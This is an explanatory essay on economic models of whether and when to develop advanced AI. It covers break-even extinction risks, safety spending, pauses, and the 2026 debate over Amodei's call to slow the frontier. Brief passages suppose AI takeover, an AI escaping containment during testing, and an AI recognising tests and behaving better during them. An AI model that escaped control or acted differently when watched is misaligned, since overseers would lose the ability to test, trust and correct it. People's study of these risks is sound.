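As before, risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, so she would be equally happy to take or refuse a coin flip that doubled or halved her consumption. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and she would refuse the coin flip.

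When γ is above 1, the gains from all possible doublings of consumption add up to a finite amount, so there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. Economists call this bounded utility.

To weigh consumption against survival, economists also need to know how much people value staying alive. They can estimate this from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones uses about this figure for an American aged 40 with 40 years left to live, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of average consumption.

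With γ at 2, a formula for yearly welfare that fits this value is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year at today's standard is worth 6, being dead is worth 0, and no amount of consumption can raise a year above 7. Infinite wealth would therefore make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is now.

Whether a gamble is worth taking also depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a gamble offers a 90% chance of tenfold consumption and a 10% chance of extinction. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, someone with γ = 2 should accept, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.9 × 6.9 ≈ 6.2, compared with 6 at today's consumption. But if the economy would grow by 2% a year anyway and she discounts the future at 2%, she should refuse, because people would eventually get most of the gain without the danger.

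### How long to keep using a dangerous technology

In *The AI Dilemma*, the journal version of his working paper, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simple model, each year of using a technology raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. The model treats all the growth and risk from those years as happening at once. If people survive, they then consume the same amount every year forever.

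At today's level of consumption, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so a 1% chance of dying is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Using the technology raises consumption by 10%, which justifies the risk. But people get richer as they use it, and a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

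| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people become 55 times richer before they stop. If γ is 2, the value of life rises roughly in line with consumption, and they stop after getting 57% richer.

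With a hazard of 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% of consumption from the start. That is more than the 10% gain, so nobody in the table should use the technology at all. Raising the yearly hazard from 1% to 2% would therefore take a person with γ at 1 from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none. Nobody can estimate the hazard of AI that precisely, so this model is a poor guide to how long people should use AI.

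### A single yes or no

In his second model, Jones calculates the largest risk of extinction worth taking, so he doesn't need to guess the actual risk. Society decides once whether to adopt AI, and if it does, everyone either dies immediately or survives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year.

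Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive in all future years. Discounting and deaths reduce the weight of later years, while births increase it. With his figures, the weight falls by 2% a year overall. If γ is 2, total welfare for each person alive at the start is

W = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

where g is the growth rate. Without AI this is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Extinction gives zero, so the break-even risk p solves

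(1 − p) × 341.7 = 325

which gives 4.9%. Immediate infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350, and the break-even risk to 7.1%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

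Jones doesn't report results for γ = 1.5, but his formula gives the figures in that row. They matter because many estimates of γ are near 1.5, where the break-even risk is twice as high as at γ = 2.

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1.

The table assumes that AI is sure to bring the gains unless it kills everyone. The median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year even after rapid AI progress. With γ at 2, that growth would justify a risk of about 2%. A 50% chance of 10% growth, with no change otherwise, would justify about 2.5%.

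These figures also apply only to extinction, so it is misleading to compare them directly with a p(doom) that includes loss of control. If an AI takeover left everyone alive but with half the welfare they would have had without AI, the break-even probability would be about 9%, nearly twice as high as for extinction.

### Why longer lives count for so much

Halving mortality to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy to 200 years. With γ at 2, this increases the break-even risk from 4.9% to 29%. Longer lives would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI did nothing for growth.

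This is because the limit on welfare applies within each year, so extra years still add to the total. Becoming infinitely rich adds 1 to the value of a year, while an additional year at today's standard of living adds 6. Risk aversion therefore has much less effect on the break-even risk once AI extends life, and the results for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are similar.

In Jones's model, the birth rate stays the same when people live longer, so the population grows and total welfare rises. In the LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) objects that AI able to double lifespans would surely change the birth rate too. If births fell as much as deaths, the population would grow no faster than before, and the break-even risk would return to 4.9%.

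The post also includes estimates that give less weight to additional people as the population grows. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the break-even risk is 52% when everyone counts equally, 36% when each doubling of the population adds the same value, and 8% under a still more cautious rule.

But the 29% figure doesn't depend on wanting a larger population. The same calculation applies to a person who cares only about her own life, discounts the future at 1% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of dying. She should accept a 29% risk to halve that chance. The disagreement is partly about whether one life of 200 years is better than two lives of 100 years, and someone who is about to die has an obvious reason to prefer the longer life.

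Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the individual view much further. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as

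(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever the risk is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% limit applies if people value a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If they discount the future at 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44%. Bostrom also considers that each extra year might matter less to someone who already expects a long life, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. If extra years lose value at the rate he takes from health economics, a person would accept at most a 40% risk of death to double her remaining years, but would still accept a 93% risk to have 1,400 years left. The 93% seems far too high, which suggests that a modest adjustment based on ordinary medical choices is a poor guide to such extreme ones.

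Bostrom leaves out future generations and warns that his results don't imply a particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic says that people alive today also care about their children and about the world not ending, two concerns that a sum of their own life-years omits.

Giving more weight to the future can make people much more or much less cautious. Jones lowers the annual discount rate from 2% to 0.55%. With γ at 2, this reduces the break-even risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the future weren't discounted at all, no risk would be worth taking.

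If AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises to 91%. Lower mortality makes the population grow faster, so the weight given to each successive year falls by 0.05% instead of 0.55%, and the future with AI counts about 11 times as much. The 91% figure assumes that this faster growth continues forever. In another of Jones's examples, annual births are fixed and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

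Like longer life, protection from other disasters would raise the break-even risk. If humanity faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, and AI could remove it, the break-even risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to just under 10%. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI might make other dangers worse, and that those dangers are probably much smaller than the danger from AI.

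### A much stricter answer from almost the same formula

Growiec and Prettner also compare a world with AI to one without it, but their break-even risks are much lower. They assume growth of 30% a year after an AI takeover, 1.75% without one, and a discount rate of 3%. With γ at 1.5, they conclude that society should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. With γ at 2, the limit is about 0.001%, or one in 87,000. One passage in their April 2026 text gives the first figure as 0.0028%, but their table, later discussion and formula all give 0.28%.

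The cause is the value they implicitly put on life. With γ at 2, their formula for yearly welfare is

u(C) = 1 − 1/C

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. A year of life is then worth C − 1 years of consumption.

Their results imply a starting value for C of about 47,000. With γ at 1, the table gives a break-even risk of 45.4%, which the formula produces only if the natural logarithm of C is about 10.76. The same starting value also reproduces their figures for γ at 1.5 and 2.

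With γ at 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would value a year of her life at almost $1.9 billion instead of $250,000. The starting value appears to be an annual income in dollars. It makes little sense as a multiple of the survival minimum, because that would mean this American could stay alive on less than a dollar a year.

The last column below shows their formula's result when a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and everything else stays the same.

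| γ | Value of a year of life in their tables, in years of consumption | Their break-even risk | Break-even risk if the value is six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

For γ = 2, C has to start at 7. Welfare without AI is then

1/0.03 − (1/7)/(0.03 + 0.0175) ≈ 30.33

and with AI it is

1/0.03 − (1/7)/(0.03 + 0.30) ≈ 32.90

so the break-even risk is 1 − 30.33/32.90, or about 8%. After this change, the formula is the same as Jones's in different units. The gap between 8% and his 4.9% comes from the faster growth and the other settings.

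Someone who thinks $250,000 is too little for a year of life has a reason to be stricter than Jones, but not to be nearly as strict as Growiec and Prettner. If survival costs $400 a year, an American who consumes $40,000 a year starts at 100 times that minimum. With γ at 2, a year of her life is worth about $4 million, and the break-even risk is about 0.5%. With γ at 1.5, the break-even risk is about 6%.

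The value of life also affects Growiec and Prettner's results for a delayed catastrophe. With γ at 1.5, they find that society should accept certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the minimum delay falls to about 63 years. Few people would accept certain extinction in 63 years for any amount of growth. The formula allows it because, at a discount rate of 3%, everything after the 63rd year has only 15% of the total weight.

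Growiec and Prettner also write that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their table supports this when γ is 1, because wealth in the distant future then keeps adding to welfare. When γ is 2, the table shows more patient people accepting a lower risk. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to maximum welfare anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner, which matters less to patient people.

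### A risk to everyone at once

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the break-even risks.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain in *The Paradox of Doom* why someone who cares about her descendants might agree with those people. When individuals die, their children can live on, but extinction leaves no survivors. A purely selfish person would consider both deaths equally bad.

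Suppose that each year a person has a 1% chance of dying from ordinary causes and a 0.1% chance of dying in an extinction. She can expect to live about 91 years, and doubling the extinction risk shortens this by about 8%. A family whose births exactly replace its deaths can expect to last 1,000 years, and doubling the extinction risk cuts this to 500.

Caring about the family in this way also removes the case in Jones's model for accepting extra risk to extend life, because if births replace deaths, longer lives don't increase the total years that family members live. Most people are probably somewhere in between, since they care about their children but don't regard them as replacements for themselves. Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary view in which a child counts for slightly less than half, because that is the share of a parent's genes it inherits.

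*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* similarly concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to risk more.

### Whose preferences count?

Poor people have more to gain from growth. Jones's formula with γ at 2 gives a break-even risk of 10% for someone who consumes half the American average, and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average. A single figure for society therefore doesn't show that the interests of richer and poorer people conflict.

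But the formula can't be trusted for the very poor. It gives life a value of zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and a negative value below that. Jones notes that living standards in the United States are about 50 times as high as in the least developed countries, so the formula would give a typical life there a negative value. People in those countries clearly want to go on living, so the formula must be wrong about them and can't show that they would welcome the gamble.

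Age matters at least as much if AI could greatly extend life. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life and a discount rate of 3%, someone who expects to live another 10 years should accept a risk of up to about 76%, compared with about 34% for someone who expects another 60 years. At a 50% risk, the older person would gain from an immediate launch and the younger one would lose.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for moving quickly, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also notes that they may not want to move quickly, for example because they care about their grandchildren. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls Bostrom's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

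Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, rather than the poor or the old, to make the decision for everyone. They think these leaders' careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk. If the leaders behave as though their risk aversion, γ, were 1, they would accept a 45% chance of extinction in the original calculation, compared with 0.28% for someone with a γ of 1.5.

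*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. He has kept building more capable AI, but that doesn't prove he is indifferent to the danger. With γ at 2, a 10 to 25% risk of extinction is far too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it also doubles their lifespans, and Amodei expects enormous advances in medicine.

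Company heads may also believe that someone else will build advanced AI if they don't. If a company head thinks her own AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a rival's has a 12% chance, she could reasonably go ahead even if she would prefer that nobody did. Her rivals might think the same about her. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls this a collective action problem. The break-even risks don't apply directly to her choice, because they compare a world with AI to one without it.

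Even a risk below the break-even level would be imposed on people who never agreed to it. The surgery comparison is weakest here because a patient can refuse an operation, and nobody else dies if it goes wrong. Bostrom points out that forgoing superintelligence has victims too. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that it might cure, and they haven't agreed to go without a cure either.

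Most people think exposing someone to a new danger is worse than failing to save her from an existing one, so the two are not quite equal. But no choice society makes could have everyone's consent. It is more practical to demand that the public decide, through elected governments, how much risk to accept.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

A break-even risk is useful only if people can tell whether the actual risk is above or below it. Experts' guesses range from 0% to almost 100%, and Growiec and Prettner decline to make their own prediction.

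Someone who thinks the sceptics (0.12%) and the worried group (20%) in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week discussion are equally likely to be right should average their forecasts and put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 10%. For the weighted average to stay below 4.9%, they would have to give the worried group less than about a one-in-four chance of being right. The comparison is rough, because both groups allowed for the possibility that nobody builds such AI, and because existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction.

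Some people reject averaging when the probabilities are so uncertain, and prefer to plan for the worst estimate they find plausible. Someone who took the 20% seriously would then refuse the gamble unless AI also extended life or γ was close to 1. This rule protects against overconfidence, but it makes the decision depend on the most pessimistic credible estimate. It is also hard to apply consistently, since people worried about nuclear war or engineered pandemics could use it to argue that going without AI is too dangerous.

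Averages become unreliable when utility has no upper limit, as is the case when γ is 1 or less. Even a one-in-a-million chance of infinite consumption then outweighs a 99% chance of extinction. Bounded utility prevents a tiny chance of enormous wealth from dominating the result, but a tiny chance of an enormously long life can still dominate it unless people discount the distant future or give less weight to each additional year.

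## Would delay or spending on safety beat a plain yes or no?

A break-even risk helps people decide whether to take AI as it is or go without it, but they may also be able to make it safer first. Suppose the break-even risk is 5% and the actual risk is 8%. If people can only accept or refuse, they should refuse. But if two years of safety research would cut the risk to 3%, they could do the research and then accept. Research can also be worth paying for when the risk is already acceptable, for example if it would cut a 4% risk to 1%.

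### How much is safety worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. Jones values a life at about $10 million, as American government agencies do, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000). If people face this risk once in the next 10 to 20 years, they could justify spending 5 to 10% of their income every year to remove it.

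Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans lost nearly 4% of a year's output, largely because they cut back on economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid-19. The comparison is also weak because people had good reason to think that staying at home would reduce infections, but nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars of AI research would buy.

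His model therefore has to guess how well the spending works. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk is unavoidable. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the rest, so the remaining risk is

δ = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

where n is total spending, measured in years of output. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

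| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best level was zero in only 13% of the simulations.

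These results look far too high given Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would reduce the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The formula appears to compare the value of survival with the cost of one year's spending, although the spending lasts ten years.

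If all ten years count, the best spending in the main case is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Jones's spending figure of 15.8% would be right if the initial risk were 10%, and 8.3% would be right if it were 5%. By a rough calculation, the best spending would be zero in about four-fifths of his main simulations.

There is still a good case for spending a smaller amount. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of American output, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify. If each life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worth it if it saves at least 10,000 lives on average. The United States has about 340 million people, so the spending only needs to lower the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%.

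Jones's main assumptions imply a reduction of only about 0.001 points, but they are guesses. They also treat the first $100 billion as hardly more useful than the next, although people have spent so little so far that some cheap and effective measures are probably still available. The calculation also leaves out the billions of people in other countries whom the same spending would protect.

Toby Ord estimated that the world spent $100 million on reducing existential risks in 2020. That is a thousandth of the amount Jones suggests, even though it covers all existential risks. AI companies have hired many more safety researchers since then. But companies get only a small part of the benefit of safety research, so Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund it.

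### Waiting for growth

If AI only made people richer, delaying it would mean losing some years of faster growth. In a forum post, Houlden (2024) adds the option of delay to Jones's model of how long to keep using a dangerous AI. Houlden also allows the economy to grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes AI less attractive. When γ is close to 1, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15.

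Houlden considers an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause makes people better off only if γ is low and they either discount the future very little or get the larger reduction in risk. Otherwise, the harm from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of added safety. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case, while the losses are around 0.4%.

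For longer pauses, Houlden assumes that the yearly risk falls by about 10% or 20% with each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause would reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would reduce it to 0.27%. The original results favoured pausing only if safety improved quickly and people had a low γ or a low discount rate.

In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code compared only similar options, so it could miss a better but very different one, such as a pause of many years instead of a few months. With the error corrected, a pause is best in some additional cases, so the original table is no longer good evidence that pausing is rarely worthwhile.

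### Waiting for cures

Delay does much more harm if AI would save lives. Suppose 1% of people die each year and AI would end these deaths. If 1,000 people launch the AI today with a 10% risk of extinction, 900 of them survive on average. If they wait a year, only 990 are alive to launch it. The risk then has to be about 9.1% or less for at least 900 to survive on average (990 × 0.909 ≈ 900), so a year's delay has to lower the risk by about one percentage point to make up for the deaths during the wait.

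The required reduction in risk is about 1% × (1 − p), where p is the risk of launching today. If p is 50%, a reduction of half a percentage point is enough, because the people who die while waiting would have had only an even chance of surviving the launch. If p is small and AI would prevent only half of deaths, the required reduction falls by roughly half.

Jones's valuation of life puts the cost of a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, so this year of waiting costs more than a year's output. Achieving the same amount of safety through spending, without delaying the cures, could be much cheaper. But money can't always replace time, because testing a system may take months no matter how many researchers work on it. Houlden also warns that more time isn't enough without investment in safety research.

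Bostrom makes a similar comparison in his 2026 paper on superintelligence, which counts only people alive today. He writes m₀ for the yearly chance of dying before AI and m₁ for the chance afterwards. If the risk of extinction starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate of r per year, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life, and m₁ at 1 in 1,400.

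But an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the next few years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive now will die decades from now, and a constant 2.5% rate makes many of those deaths happen much sooner. The table shows the best delay under each death rate when the initial extinction risk is 20%.

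| Yearly fall in extinction risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 9.5 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

A yearly fall of 5% means the risk drops from 20% to 19% in the first year. The longest delays in the last column are slightly too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, Bostrom's conclusion that most worthwhile delays last only a few years depends partly on the high death rate he uses.

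People should wait longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the lives lost in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, they don't need to wait long.

Bostrom thinks safety will improve fastest after a company has built superintelligent AI but before it deploys the system widely, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. He therefore often recommends developing AI quickly and pausing for a few months or years at the end, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes the company could contain the system during testing. Someone who thinks it could escape would want an earlier pause.

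Medical progress without AI would reduce the number of people who die during a delay. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to no more deaths among them than a delay of less than ten years would today.

### Learning before it is too late

Waiting can also show whether AI is dangerous. According to Jones, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) found that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. If people could undo the harm, they could adopt the technology at once and give it up if it turned out badly.

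Suppose a new AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if used, and a 90% chance of being safe and ending all deaths. Five years of testing would reveal which, but about 4% of people would die in that time at today's death rate. Losing 4% is better than taking a 10% risk of losing everyone, so people who value all these lives equally should wait. If the tests would detect only a fifth of dangerous systems, they would lower the risk by just two percentage points and wouldn't be worth the wait.

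Bostrom concludes that people should use the results of repeated tests to decide when to launch an AI system, instead of fixing a date in advance. They should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This would help only if whoever is in charge is willing to stop, and it would work less well if the AI can recognise a test and behave better during it.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

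Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), reached a very different conclusion by counting future generations. It estimates how many people could live in the nearby universe if humanity settled it. Even if they were all biological humans, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. That seems to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible.

But extinction would prevent all of those lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few years of delay would lose only a tiny part of the total. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, because one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years. If only existing people count, the same reduction justifies a delay of about one year.

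Bostrom hasn't necessarily changed his mind. He wrote in 2003 that people who care only about those already alive would have to balance safety against speed. His 2026 paper leaves future generations for later work. He suggested in a reply to a critic that concern for existing people might be one part of a more complex view, or one group in a "moral parliament" that represents several theories.

The two views are hard to combine by averaging. Someone who gave the 2003 view only a millionth of the weight would still accept about ten extra years of delay for each percentage point of safety. A moral parliament might avoid this if no theory got more votes just because it involved larger numbers.

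Even someone who takes the 2003 view should sometimes prefer to move quickly. If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction and AI would remove them, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is much less than the roughly 0.8 points needed to make up for ordinary deaths, but delay would not achieve even that if safety research had stopped making progress.

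*The standard case for delaying AI* argues that people who use the 2003 argument to support delay often rely on assumptions that aren't utilitarian. For example, a utilitarian who counts all worthwhile lives would have to ask whether AI systems that replaced humans might have good lives too. If they did, human extinction would not necessarily destroy most of the future's value.

### How a pause could backfire

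The calculations so far assume that a delay works as intended. Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Governments might write rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. They might exempt military projects, and research might then move from companies to armies. Development might continue in secret or in countries that care less about safety, and enforcing a worldwide pause might require dangerous powers of surveillance and control.

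If a pause came too early and achieved little, people might also be less willing to accept another when it mattered more. Chips and software could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced very suddenly once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because there might always be a reason to wait a little longer.

Some of these problems are less serious if the leading company pauses only for as long as its lead lasts. A company three months ahead could stop for three months without any new government powers, and the pause would end when competitors caught up. But in a close race, this allows very little time. A government could order a longer pause, and an agreement between governments could prevent work from moving abroad, though both would increase the danger of excessive control or a permanent ban.

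A permanent ban would be a disaster for people who hope AI will cure them, but might be acceptable to someone who thinks superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone. The risk of sudden progress after a pause is also a reason to restrict chips and research as well as large training runs. These replies don't remove the practical problems, but they do suggest that a short, late pause with a clear test for ending it would be safer than an open-ended one.

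### The 2026 dispute

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thought another year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. He had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023, when AI was too weak to act coherently by itself or carry out serious cyberattacks.

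International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* quotes Amodei as calling it "reckless" to build AI too fast. He also wrote that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how much Amodei's two-year delay would have to reduce the risk. In 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. Suppose, for simplicity, that this means extinction and that AI would otherwise end all deaths. At today's death rate, the delay would be worthwhile for existing people if it cut the risk to below 23.8%. With Bostrom's higher death rate, the risk would have to fall below 21.2%. A "substantial" reduction should easily meet the first requirement and probably the second, provided that everyone slowed down together.

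Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body that would test new models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's full plan, which included agreements first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide.

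President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The article also expresses doubt that companies will restrain themselves, citing the warning of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related tasks, and that more than 100 other employees were following. If 150 people cost $1 million each, an invented figure, the total would be $150 million a year, far less than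 the $100 billion Jones suggests for the whole country. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, so the delay will slow Anthropic's progress by less than six weeks.

Amodei also wants a law to slow down AI that helps build its successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension. Such a delay resembles Bostrom's late pause, because people would have time to study a finished model before using it to build a more capable one. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI is allowed to become.

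So far, competitors have not all slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic loses its lead, its caution may have little effect on when cures or dangerous AI arrive. The delay could still help if it produced safety methods that other companies adopted, or made a law more likely.

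Critics disagree about whether Amodei is asking for too much or too little. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, fears that big companies would write the rules to keep out smaller rivals, and that nobody would control the officials in charge of stopping AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even Anthropic's precautions "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is still racing to build superintelligence. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.
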